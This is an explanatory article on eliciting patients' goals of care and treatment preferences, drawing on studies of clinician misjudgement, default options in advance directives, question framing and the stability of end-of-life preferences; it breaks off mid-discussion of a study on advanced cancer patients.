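# Eliciting patients' goals of care and treatment preferences instead of assuming them

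## What are goals of care, and which decisions depend on them?

Goals of care are the overall aims of a patient's medical treatment, such as curing a disease, living as long as possible, staying at home or being free of pain. They matter because many medical decisions have no answer that suits everyone. Two people with the same disease and the same test results can reasonably choose differently if one would put up with months of nausea to live somewhat longer and the other would not. A doctor can find out what a patient prefers by asking, which the medical literature calls elicitation. Quite often, nobody asks, and the doctor assumes a preference instead. Software that gives medical advice can also rely on such assumptions.

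In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman has metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread from where it began). Her first chemotherapy has stopped working, and her oncologist offers a different drug (second-line chemotherapy) that might hold the disease back for a while but will probably make her feel worse. Her record contains scans, pathology reports and a list of medicines, but no recent measurement of her kidney function and nothing about her wishes.

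The kidney result is a missing fact. Suppose the drug is carboplatin. The kidneys clear it from the blood, so oncologists calculate the dose from the rate at which the kidneys filter, using the Calvert formula:

dose (mg) = target exposure × (filtration rate + 25)

With a target exposure of 5, a woman whose kidneys filter 90 millilitres a minute gets 575 mg of carboplatin, and one whose kidneys filter 50 gets 375 mg. Sandhu, Adattini and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction*, prefer a directly measured filtration rate for this calculation and accept an estimate when that isn't feasible. For the related drug cisplatin, they advise doctors to avoid it when the estimated rate falls below 45. The oncologist therefore orders a test, and two competent laboratories will get roughly the same result, whatever the patient's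 opinion.

Laboratory tests and other patients' answers can't show how she weighs time against side effects, but the oncologist can ask her. In *Living longer or living better*, a survey of people who had survived head and neck cancer, 53% favoured quality of life, 21.8% favoured length of life and 25.2% valued both equally. A doctor who assumed the majority answer for everyone would have misjudged nearly half of them. Because these were survivors, the percentages may not apply to a woman with metastatic disease, but preferences probably vary similarly among patients like her. *Quality or quantity of life* (2025), a study from a community hospital in the United States, had cancer patients aged 65 or over respond to one statement: "Maintaining my quality of life is more important to me than living longer." Her response wouldn't show how much time she would give up or for what, but it would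 still reveal more about her preference than anything now in her record.

A patient's treatment choice can reflect her beliefs about the facts more than her values. *Treatment Classification by Intent in Oncology* (2024) notes that patients who receive palliative chemotherapy, which isn't meant to cure, often have false expectations of it. If a patient agrees to a new drug because she thinks it might cure her, the oncologist has learned little about what she would trade for a few more months. Dosing rules can also depend on the aim of treatment. For patients with moderately reduced kidney function, the high-dose methotrexate guideline that Sandhu and colleagues describe keeps the full dose if the patient is fit and the treatment is meant to cure, and otherwise advises a 25% reduction or a different protocol.

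### From values to code status

Four terms describe what a patient wants at different levels of detail, and values are the broadest. *Precision medicine for older adults with multimorbidity* (2026) describes values as lasting beliefs about what makes life meaningful, such as dignity, self-sufficiency or connection to other people, and treats them as the reasons behind a person's goals. Goals, such as getting to a family event or staying at home for as long as possible, are more specific and change with circumstances.

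"Goals of care" is a technical term that people have used loosely. In *Use and Meaning of “Goals of Care” in the Healthcare Literature*, Secunda, Wirpsa and colleagues set out to define it. They searched three databases in October 2018, kept 214 texts about serious illness, and coded each use of the phrase in 90 of them. They defined goals of care as "the overarching aims of medical care for a patient". The patient's values and priorities inform these aims, the clinical situation limits them, and the aims guide decisions about using or withholding particular treatments.

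Under this definition, the aims of the woman in the clinic are her own, as is their ranking when they conflict. They also have to be attainable. Most metastatic cancers can't be cured, so she can hope for a cure, but it probably can't be the goal that guides her care. Once she has a goal, the oncologist can ask whether each proposed treatment helps her reach it.

Writers disagree about how many goals there are to choose from. Some of the texts that Secunda and colleagues reviewed place every patient on a line from survival only to comfort only. *The Pitfalls of Utilizing “Goals of Care” as a Clinical Buzz Phrase* (2020) proposes, as a first step, three primary aims: cure, prolonging life, or comfort. The paper calls this somewhat reductive but defends it as a shared vocabulary for a hospital team. Other writers allow several goals at once, such as independence, support for the family or a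 good death. A short list is easier to record but leaves out a lot. A woman who wants to reach her grandson's graduation, at home and with a clear head, wants both to live longer and to be comfortable, and a form that allows only one choice would omit one of those goals.

A treatment preference is a wish for or against a particular treatment, so it is narrower than a goal. She might accept the chemotherapy provided she can stop if it keeps her in bed. Code status is narrower still. It is a medical order about what hospital staff should do if her heart or breathing stops. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* (2018), a study of patients at Stanford's hospital, lists four options there. "Full Code" sets no limits on resuscitation. "Partial Code" rules out some measures, such as a breathing tube. "DNR" (do not resuscitate) allows a natural death if the heart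 stops, and "Comfort Care" restricts treatment to relieving symptoms. *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* (2021) includes code status in goals of care, along with other life-sustaining measures and symptom treatment.

Each level narrows the next, and inferences are only reliable in that direction. If she values a clear head above nearly everything, that affects her goals, which in turn affect whether the chemotherapy is worth having. A DNR order doesn't settle whether she should have it. Neither does her having accepted chemotherapy in the past, because *Treatment Classification by Intent in Oncology* reports that some patients will tolerate side effects in return for relief from the tumour's symptoms, so she may have accepted it for comfort.

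"Full Code" is the least informative entry because it may not reflect anyone's choice. It is the default order at Stanford, and *Policy nudges toward medicalizing death and their impact on planetary health* (2025) describes Canadian hospital policies that apply it whenever the record contains no goals-of-care conversation. On the screen, an order nobody discussed can look identical to one the patient chose. *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024) illustrates this with a teaching case. A 75-year-old woman with metastatic cancer arrives at hospital struggling to breathe, and the only record of her wishes is a "Full Code" order from a knee replacement five years earlier. Her daughter tells the team to do everything. The woman dies after a week in intensive care, in pain and delirious, and her daughter is left wondering whether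 she made the right choice.

The meaning of "goals of care" has shifted in the same way. In earlier work on intensive care records, members of Secunda's group found that clinicians used the phrase to signal a poor prognosis, describe conflict with a family or justify limits on treatment, and rarely to record what the patient wanted. A note that reads "goals of care discussed" may therefore not state any goal. Secunda and colleagues also cite a study of intensive care family meetings that physicians had announced as goals-of-care discussions, in which fewer than 4% of the words spoken concerned the patient's preferences or values.

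### Effective care and preference-sensitive care

Some medical decisions need less attention to the patient's values. The usual way to sort them comes from John Wennberg, a Dartmouth physician who studied regional differences in US medical treatment. Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, calls care "effective" when its benefits so far outweigh its risks that virtually every patient with the medical need should have it. His example is the regular eye examination for people with diabetes, which guidelines at the time recommended at least every two years. The usual problem with effective care is underuse. In several regions, fewer than half of older people with diabetes had the examination, and the best regions reached only about 75%.

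Care is preference-sensitive when the reasonable options involve real trade-offs in the length or quality of life. Wennberg's example is surgery for early breast cancer, where the better option depends on which drawbacks the woman minds more. She can have the whole breast removed (mastectomy), and may then want a prosthesis or reconstruction. Or she can have only the tumour removed (lumpectomy), which can mean radiation or chemotherapy and living with the risk that the cancer returns in the breast.

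A higher rate of eye examinations is better, but the right rate of lumpectomy is whatever results when informed women choose. The rates in Wennberg's data don't look like the result of informed choice. In 1992–93, among women on Medicare (the public insurance for older Americans) who had early breast cancer, 48% had a lumpectomy in Elyria, Ohio, 23% in neighboring Cleveland, 12% in Columbus, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota.

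Wennberg rejects the explanation that women in Columbus simply like lumpectomy less, mainly because trials of decision aids (standard materials that explain the options and help patients sort out their preferences) showed that physicians' opinions and patients' preferences don't correlate well. He also reports that when two group practices, in Denver and Seattle, gave men with enlarged prostates such an aid for choosing between surgery and watchful waiting, surgery rates fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma didn't change. Two practices and one comparison site from the early 1990s are thin support for a claim about surgery in general, but they make it hard to believe that the earlier rate reflected what those men wanted.

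Wennberg's third category, supply-sensitive care, covers services such as doctor visits and hospital stays, whose frequency tends to rise with the number of doctors and beds available.

The woman's second-line chemotherapy looks preference-sensitive, since *Treatment Classification by Intent in Oncology* describes the benefit of purely palliative chemotherapy as highly debated. But the category depends on the decision and the patient, so the same treatment can be classified differently. A drug that added years with mild side effects would come close to effective care, though she could still refuse it. If she also has diabetes, the eye examination moves toward preference-sensitive care, because it takes a morning and protects sight over years that she may not have. Clinicians therefore first need to settle whether her values could change the answer, which takes clinical knowledge as well as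 tact.

### Making the decision now, or ahead of time

Shared decision-making is the standard method for preference-sensitive decisions. Wennberg quotes a definition of it as helping patients "make informed, values-based choices among two or more medically reasonable alternatives". The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025), the ethics chapter of its resuscitation guidelines, breaks the process into steps. The clinician checks that the patient understands her condition, explains the options and their likely outcomes, elicits her goals and values, recommends the option that fits them best, and supports her in choosing. Elicitation comes before the recommendation because the recommendation would otherwise rest on someone else's values. The guideline strongly discourages giving the patient a menu of options and leaving her to choose alone.

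Advance care planning happens earlier, and McMahan and colleagues trace how its meaning has widened. From the 1970s it mostly meant filling in legal forms, especially after a 1990 law required American hospitals to inform patients of their right to make their own healthcare decisions. In 2017, an international panel of more than 50 experts redefined it as a process that helps adults of any age, healthy or ill, to understand and share their values, life goals and preferences for medical care. It includes preparing a surrogate, the person who will make decisions if the patient no longer can.

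Such planning can produce an advance directive, a document that states a person's treatment wishes, names a surrogate, or both. The American Heart Association warns that directives can be hard to interpret in an emergency and often aren't in the medical record. For resuscitation, it prefers portable orders for life-sustaining treatment (POLST), which turn the patient's wishes into medical orders signed by a clinician and by the patient or surrogate.

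McMahan and colleagues give their teaching case a second ending, in which this planning took place. The hospital doctor finds a social worker's note that names the patient's sister as her decision-maker. It also records that, if the patient were dying, she would want to have her family around her and be "not hooked up to machines like my mom was in the end". Because the note records what she values, it is far more useful to the team than the old code status was. The team makes her comfortable and the family comes in. This is called goal-concordant care, meaning care that matches the patient's own goals.

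### What fills the gap when nobody asks

Clinicians commonly assume, without asking, that a patient wants maximal treatment, puts cure before comfort, and wants full disclosure of her diagnosis and prognosis. *Patient values informing medical treatment* (2017) reports that doctors generally prioritise prolonging life unless patients communicate other values. Secunda and colleagues found authors who describe cure and survival as the implicit goal of the whole health system. Assuming that goal is reasonable in much of medicine, such as when setting a broken wrist, which requires no prior conversation about values. The assumption becomes less reliable as cure becomes less likely and treatments become harder to bear.

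Disclosure is a slightly different case. Brown and Hu-Collins (2025), in *Communication training for effective Goals of Patient Care conversations in acute care*, treat providing full information as part of the standard for good care. That standard is hard to fault as an account of what clinicians should be ready to offer, but using it to predict how much this particular woman wants to hear, and when, means making another assumption about her.

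It would also be a mistake to assume that a 78-year-old with advanced cancer values comfort over living longer. *Treatment Classification by Intent in Oncology* cites a study that asked patients whether they would want chemotherapy if it might extend their lives by one week. Of those receiving chemotherapy near the end of life, 86% said yes, as did 60% of those not receiving it.

Sometimes, though, a default (what happens if nobody states a preference) is unavoidable. When someone's heart stops, treatment has to start at once, the patient can't speak, and relatives may be out of reach or overwhelmed. The American Heart Association generally advises starting resuscitation in uncertain cases while continuing to find out what the patient would have wanted, presumably because a team can stop once a DNR order turns up but can't make up for starting half an hour late. This default has drawbacks,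 as the week in intensive care in McMahan's case suggests. According to the guideline, some critics would prioritise resuscitation for people with a better chance of surviving with intact brain function. The guideline also describes an alternative for patients who are extremely unlikely to benefit, in which the clinician tells the family that there will be no resuscitation unless they object.

None of this justifies relying on a default in the oncology clinic, where the woman can say what she wants and a decision about second-line chemotherapy can usually wait a few days. If she collapses in the car park before anyone has asked her, the ambulance crew will have to start treatment without knowing her preferences.

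## What do clinicians wrongly assume that patients want?

An oncologist who assumes that a patient wants every available treatment may be right. If the assumption is wrong, though, the oncologist probably won't find out, because a mistake about values doesn't show on a scan. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, call this kind of mistake a preference misdiagnosis. By a preference diagnosis they mean the doctor's inference about what a patient would choose if she were fully informed. In *Patients’ Preferences Matter*, the longer report behind the article, they write it as a formula. Doctors tend to treat the right treatment, T, as a function of the medical diagnosis alone. Mulley and colleagues add a second term:

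T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

Here D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis and D<sub>P</sub> the preference diagnosis, and an error in either can lead to the wrong treatment.

One example is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Her surgeon insists on a mastectomy, the operation goes well, and the pathologist confirms the cancer. Afterwards she talks to a friend who turned down surgery and took hormone therapy to slow her cancer, because she expected to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have done the same. She never mentions this, so the surgeon has no reason to advise the next patient differently.

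The surgeon didn't know what mattered to Susan, and she didn't know her options. The second problem is common. In a US study that Mulley and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of patients having a planned procedure to open a narrowed heart artery believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. In a Toronto trial, 75% of patients with stable angina preferred surgery when they had no decision aid, compared with 58% when they had one.

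Some of this evidence is uncertain. The 40% fall in prostate surgery among well-informed men came from an observational study. Mulley and colleagues note that a later randomised trial found the same reduction but was too small for the result to be statistically significant. A British trial, also too small, found that more men chose surgery.

### What doctors thought breast cancer patients valued

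According to the article, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

Both comparisons come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), a study meant to produce a questionnaire. On average, 17 patients and 21 providers answered each of its surveys. *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008) appears to be an earlier conference presentation of the same work. In it, 15 patients and 14 providers answered about surgery, and 17 patients and 27 providers answered about chemotherapy and hormone therapy. With samples of that size, 7% is probably one woman, and 59% is ten women out of 17.

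The wording has also changed between sources. Respondents picked three goals from a list, so "top priority" probably means one of their top three. According to Mulley and colleagues, not one doctor thought that avoiding a prosthesis was important to women considering breast reconstruction, while 35% of the women did. But in the conference data, 28% of providers rated it very or extremely important, as did 77% of patients. Providers and patients did differ, but "not one doctor" can only be right if it refers to top-three choices.

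The same team later surveyed many more women. In *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012), at least 30% of the 440 survivors of early breast cancer who responded put keeping the breast in their top three. A companion survey about chemotherapy, also titled *Measuring decision quality*, covered 352 women. Living as long as possible was in the top three for 92% of those who had had chemotherapy and 84% of those who hadn't, fairly close to the 96% that providers had guessed.

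These women were looking back on treatment, and providers in the surgery survey answered only knowledge questions, so there is no new measure of the gap between what providers assume and what patients want. Still, the gap looks much smaller than the 2012 article suggests. The providers may have been roughly right about how much patients as a group valued length of life.

### Resuscitation, survival and burden

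Stronger evidence that doctors misread individual patients comes from hospitals. *A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (SUPPORT investigators, 1995) studied 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Nearly half of the patients died within six months.

For the first two years the investigators only observed. When a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation, the doctor knew it in only 47% of cases. Doctors wrote 46% of DNR orders in the last two days of the patient's life, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

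The investigators then tried to fix this. They randomised groups of physicians, who treated 4,804 patients in total, either to continue as usual or to receive help. The help included forecasts of each patient's survival up to six months, likely outcome if resuscitated, and risk of severe disability at two months. A trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to elicit preferences, explain likely outcomes and encourage planning.

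The intervention didn't work. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their physician, compared with 37% in the control group. The timing of DNR orders, days in intensive care, reported pain and use of hospital resources didn't improve either. Physicians' knowledge of which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation may have improved slightly (adjusted ratio 1.22), but the confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.49, is also consistent with no effect.

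The trial can't show that finding out patients' preferences makes no difference, because most patients in the intervention group still never discussed them with their doctor. The intervention that failed only added forecasts and a nurse to an otherwise unchanged routine. The 47% figure is also three decades old, so it's a poor estimate of what doctors know now.

SUPPORT's figure concerns a single procedure, but in *Understanding the Treatment Preferences of Seriously Ill Patients*, Fried, Bradley and colleagues (2002) asked what makes people change their minds about treatment in general. They interviewed 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Participants considered treatments they would die without, which were either low-burden (a short hospital stay with measures such as intravenous antibiotics) or high-burden (at least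 a month in hospital with measures such as intensive care).

If a low-burden treatment would return them to their current health, 98.7% of patients wanted it. Of those, 11.2% would refuse it if the burden was high. The expected outcome mattered much more than the burden. Even with the low-burden treatment, 74.4% would refuse if they would survive with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% would refuse if the impairment was cognitive.

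The interviewers then varied the chance of a bad outcome, and fewer participants accepted treatment as it rose. The risk of impairment deterred more of them than the risk of death did, apparently because many considered surviving with some impairments worse than dying.

So a doctor who assumes that a patient wants treatment will almost always be right when the treatment is easy and recovery is likely, but usually wrong when the likely result is severe impairment. Preferences in the study didn't differ by diagnosis, so knowing whether a patient had cancer or heart failure wouldn't have improved the guess.

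However, these answers were about imagined situations, and *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns that hypothetical preferences are a dubious guide to what sick people want. Fried's participants were seriously ill, but many were imagining impairments they didn't have. Someone who says at 70 that she would rather die than depend on others for washing and dressing might feel differently once she needs that help.

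### How much patients want to know

Doctors can also misjudge how much a patient wants to hear. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a patient should be told of a metastatic cancer diagnosis, whether a patient should be told of a terminal prognosis, and who should decide about life support.

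| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient the prognosis | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Korean American and Mexican American respondents more often wanted the family to handle these matters. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than any other factor the researchers examined. But the results don't support disclosing less to Korean American patients.

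If respondents' answers about prognosis match what they would want for themselves, a doctor who told everyone their prognosis would go against the wishes of about 46% of them. A doctor who followed the majority view in each ethnic group would tell only the African American and European American patients. That policy would still be wrong for about 38% of respondents, so knowing a patient's ethnicity improves the guess only a little. It would keep the prognosis from the 35% of Korean Americans and 48% of Mexican Americans who thought patients should hear it.

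That supposition is also optimistic, because the survey asked what "a patient" should hear, and a healthy person at a senior centre may answer differently from someone waiting for her own biopsy result. Blackhall and colleagues concluded that physicians should ask each patient whether she wants to receive information and make decisions or leave this to her family.

Later research found that many people with advanced cancer want information they aren't given. In *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure*, Enzinger, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied 590 patients whose metastatic cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only 17.6% recalled a physician telling them. Some may have forgotten or misunderstood what they heard, but probably too few to explain the gap. But about three in ten didn't say they wanted an estimate, so routinely announcing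 one would also be a mistake.

More recent evidence on particular communities is mostly indirect. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 cancer clinicians about software that predicts death within six months. A social worker told them that many of her Chinese immigrant patients want a definite number, because funerals matter a great deal to them and they have relatives to speak to and arrangements to make. An oncologist in the same study worried that a prediction would disturb the peace that some patients reach as they decline. Both were describing patients they knew, and their accounts don't show how common such wishes are. But a clinician who had read only the Los Angeles figures and applied them to Asian Americans in general would have guessed wrong about many of the social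 worker's patients.

### Assuming that a patient wants less

Mulley and colleagues mostly describe patients who received more treatment than they wanted. Doctors also make the opposite mistake, which can be just as hard to see because a patient who never hears about an operation is unlikely to complain that she didn't get it.

*Patient Age and Decisions To Withhold Life-Sustaining Treatments from Seriously Ill, Hospitalized Adults* (Hamel, Teno and colleagues, 1999) compared decisions about SUPPORT patients of different ages, after adjusting for prognosis and patients' preferences. With each decade of age, the rate of decisions to withhold treatment rose by 15% for ventilators, 19% for surgery and 12% for dialysis.

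Physicians withheld treatment from older patients more often partly because they underestimated how much these patients wanted life-extending care. When the researchers adjusted for this error, the link between age and withholding treatment became weaker. In the same hospitals, doctors often didn't know that a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation. Making doctors generally more cautious about treatment would have reduced that error, but it would also have led them to withhold more care from older patients who wanted it.

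Either mistake might be more likely for the 78-year-old woman considering second-line chemotherapy because of her age. Her oncologist might offer the drug because oncologists usually offer the next drug, or play it down because she is old. Neither reason reflects her views. She might be like Susan, or like the patients on chemotherapy near the end of life who said they would accept more of it for one extra week.

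Doctors can misjudge the quality of a disabled patient's life. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 practising US physicians for *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care*, and 82.4% thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. But when Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox*, just over half of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

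The physicians' survey didn't measure treatment decisions, and a doctor can believe that disability makes life harder while still offering a disabled patient every treatment. But when someone who has used a wheelchair for 20 years arrives with pneumonia, a doctor who wouldn't want to live that way may assume that the patient would turn down a ventilator. Fried's results could encourage this mistake, because many people without severe impairments said they would refuse treatment that left them with one. The results don't show that people who already live with an impairment want less treatment.

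Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that most ethnic minority patients with advanced cancer die without a documented serious illness conversation (a structured talk about the illness, its likely course and the patient's goals). They suggest that clinicians may assume that these patients don't want this conversation, or have more trouble understanding medical information. This is their interpretation of earlier research, as they interviewed clinicians and not patients, and they also cite uncertainty about prognosis as a cause. If nobody raises the subject, a patient may stay silent, and clinicians can mistake her silence for reluctance, so the assumption can seem correct even if it is wrong.

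Mulley and colleagues include one clear case of patients wanting more treatment once they understood their options. In a study of back pain, the share choosing surgery for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, rose from 29% to 39% when patients were fully informed. For herniated discs, it fell from 47% to 32%. The difference makes sense because most people with a herniated disc eventually get better without surgery, while people with stenosis generally don't.

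### Are the guesses good enough on average?

A defender of clinical judgement could accept all this and still argue that experienced doctors are right about what most patients want. Asking takes time and upsets some patients, and a good guess might work nearly as well.

The breast surgery survey offers some support for this. Sepucha and colleagues used the women's goals and cancer stage to predict which operation each would have, and 89% had the predicted operation. Women whose surgery matched the prediction were no more confident in their decision than the others. They were slightly more likely to say they would choose the same operation again (91% against 85%), but that difference could be due to chance. Yet *Decision Making about Surgery for Early Stage Breast Cancer* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2011) found that only 48.6% of breast surgery patients reported being asked which treatment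 they preferred, which may mean that the surgeons didn't need to ask.

There are reasons to doubt that. The researchers fitted their model to the operations the women had already had, so it was bound to predict those operations fairly well. The women rated their goals about two and a half years after the decision, and by then a woman who had lost a breast might have come to care less about keeping it. Only 57% knew that women live equally long after either operation. Mismatches were also more common among the women who preferred mastectomy, 80.5% of whom had surgery that fitted their goals, compared with 92.6% of those who preferred to keep the breast.

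Guessing is even harder to justify for chemotherapy. *Measuring decision quality* found that whether women received it was related to their age and their tumour's hormone receptors, but not meaningfully to any of their goals. Only 42.9% of the women recalled a doctor asking whether they wanted chemotherapy, even though guidelines leave that choice to the patient in most stage I cases. The paper suggests that providers may be deciding on clinical features with little regard for goals, but acknowledges that the questionnaire may have missed the goals that mattered. About four in five women gave the top score to living as long as possible, so that answer did little to distinguish those who had chemotherapy from those who didn't.

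High overall accuracy can hide very poor accuracy for the patients who most need to be asked. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 30 don't, and that doctors are right about all 70 but recognise only 47% of the others, as in SUPPORT, which is about 14 people. The doctors are then right about 84 of the 100 patients. All 16 errors concern patients who don't want resuscitation, so more than half of that group could receive it against their wishes. A computer model that always predicted the majority preference would be wrong about all 30.

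Errors in opposite directions don't make up for each other. If a hospital operated on one patient with a herniated disc who would have refused surgery, and didn't operate on one with stenosis who would have agreed to it, its surgery rate would be right but both patients would have had the wrong care.

Doctors can assume a goal more safely when patients differ little on it. *Association Between Surgery Preference and Receipt in Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* recorded how women with a very early form of breast cancer rated their goals before surgery, on a scale from 0 to 10. The median rating for reducing the chance of recurrence was 10, and the middle half of the women all gave it a 10. The median for keeping the breast was 7, with the middle half ranging from 5 to 10. A surgeon hardly needs to ask whether a patient wants to avoid recurrence, but does need to ask how much she wants to keep her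 breast, because assuming a 7 would badly misrepresent many of the women.

Data on what patients prefer as a group can still be useful before the individual patient speaks. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* recommends that doctors treat these data as a provisional diagnosis, then check it by explaining the options and watching how the patient reacts. For example, a surgeon who knows that women differ a lot in how much they care about keeping the breast, but very little in how much they care about recurrence, can raise keeping the breast first.

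## Do patients have fixed preferences, or do defaults create them?

A doctor can misjudge what a patient wants only if the patient wants something in particular. On one view, patients nearly always have a preference before anyone asks, and elicitation uncovers it. On another view, many people have no settled opinion about ventilators or feeding tubes, and they form one while answering the question. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, argue that people are likely to construct their preferences about end-of-life care because they rarely make such choices and often don't find out whether a choice served them well.

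The person asking has a different job under each view. If the patient already has a preference, an oncologist mainly has to avoid distorting it. A clear questionnaire or a computer program might do that just as well, and one good answer should last until something important changes. If the patient constructs her preference during the conversation, her answer depends partly on the order of the options and the choice of facts. Whoever chose them, whether a clinician, a form designer or a programmer, shares responsibility for her answer. It is also harder to say that a doctor guessed her preference wrong, because she may not have had a definite one before the conversation.

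### Forms with an answer already marked

Halpern and colleagues tested this with legally valid advance directives. They recruited 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and randomly gave each patient one of three forms. Every form offered the same overall goals (extending life, or minimising pain and suffering) and the same choices about particular treatments. The researchers had already marked comfort and refusal of life support on one form, and life extension and acceptance of life support on another. Patients could cross out a marked option and initial a different one. The third form had no marks, so patients had to choose for themselves.

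Of the patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when it was the pre-selected option, 61% when no option was pre-selected, and 43% when life extension was. Choices about particular treatments followed the same pattern. For example, 54% refused a feeding tube on the comfort form, 45% on the form with no default, and 26% on the life-extension form.

An investigator then phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed just the person he had named to make decisions for him, and the other never returned a new form. Satisfaction with the planning was high in all three groups. Halpern and colleagues concluded that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care.

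The phone call is weaker evidence for this than it looks because it also had a default, which was to keep the existing form. Pennsylvania law required two witnesses or a notary for a new one. Some patients may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that a pre-printed X had swayed them.

The results also suggest that some patients' preferences didn't come from the form. If no patient chose an option merely because the form favoured the other one, then about 43% would have chosen comfort on any of the forms, 23% wouldn't have chosen it on any of them, and the remaining 34% made a choice that depended on the form. These shares are rough, because each group had only about 30 completed forms, but they fit a mixture of the two views better than either view alone.

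In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), Halpern's team repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. The table shows what share of the patients who returned a valid form chose comfort.

| Option marked in advance | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension | 43% | 37.5% |

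By the same calculation, the form decided the goal for about 26% of patients in the second trial.

This time the researchers also followed the patients for a median of 18 months, mainly to see whether a pre-selected option would reduce the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital. Neither option did, and the trial ruled out a meaningful reduction from either. The median was 554 days with the comfort form, 550 with the life-extension form and 486 with the unmarked one. The groups did not differ in quality of life, place of death, admissions to hospital or intensive care, or the cost of inpatient care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says he had expected a comfort default to improve quality of life and lower costs.

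One likely reason for the lack of effect is that the forms changed few patients' instructions. Only 264 of the 492 patients in the analysis returned a valid form. If the rest count as not having chosen comfort, 33.9% of patients given the comfort form chose it, compared with 22.0% of those given the life-extension form. The outcome comparison therefore depended on about 12 patients in every 100, whose care would have differed only if they had become unable to decide and someone had then read the form.

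### The same facts in different words

The wording of a question can influence the answer even when no option is pre-selected. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people read the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. The two versions were equivalent, just as "90 of 100 patients survive" is equivalent to "10 of 100 patients die". In all three groups, including the physicians, surgery was considerably more attractive to people who read the chances of living.

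Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the two treatments instead of leaving them unidentified. This effect is harder to call a distortion, because it suggests that people already had opinions about surgery and radiation and applied them once they knew which treatments they were comparing. The respondents were imagining a cancer they didn't have, so the experiment can't show how strongly wording affects someone who has just been diagnosed.

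Thinking longer may not change the preferences patients express. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a study that asked hospitalised patients with serious illnesses about life support in four situations. Some patients were made to respond intuitively and others were encouraged to deliberate, but the two groups expressed similar preferences. The quick answers may already have reflected what the patients valued, or deliberation may change little unless the patient also learns something new. Either way, if an oncologist has framed a choice badly, telling the patient to take her time probably won't fix the problem.

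### How long an answer lasts

If preferences already exist and elicitation only uncovers them, patients should usually give the same answer when asked again. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than older people without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall rate.

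A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients in total. In ten of these studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer even once during a study, so studies that ask more often will tend to find more instability. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of changing her answer each time she is asked again. After one repeat, 10% of patients have changed. After six, 47% have changed at least once, even though 90% give the same answer as last time at any given interview. Among the 15 better-quality studies, each additional assessment was associated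 with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

*The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) reports on 104 patients whose advanced cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy and whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most. They closely resemble the 78-year-old woman in the oncology clinic, though most were younger. Interviewers asked whether they would prefer treatment that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if they wouldn't live as long. At first, 53% chose longer life and 47% chose comfort.

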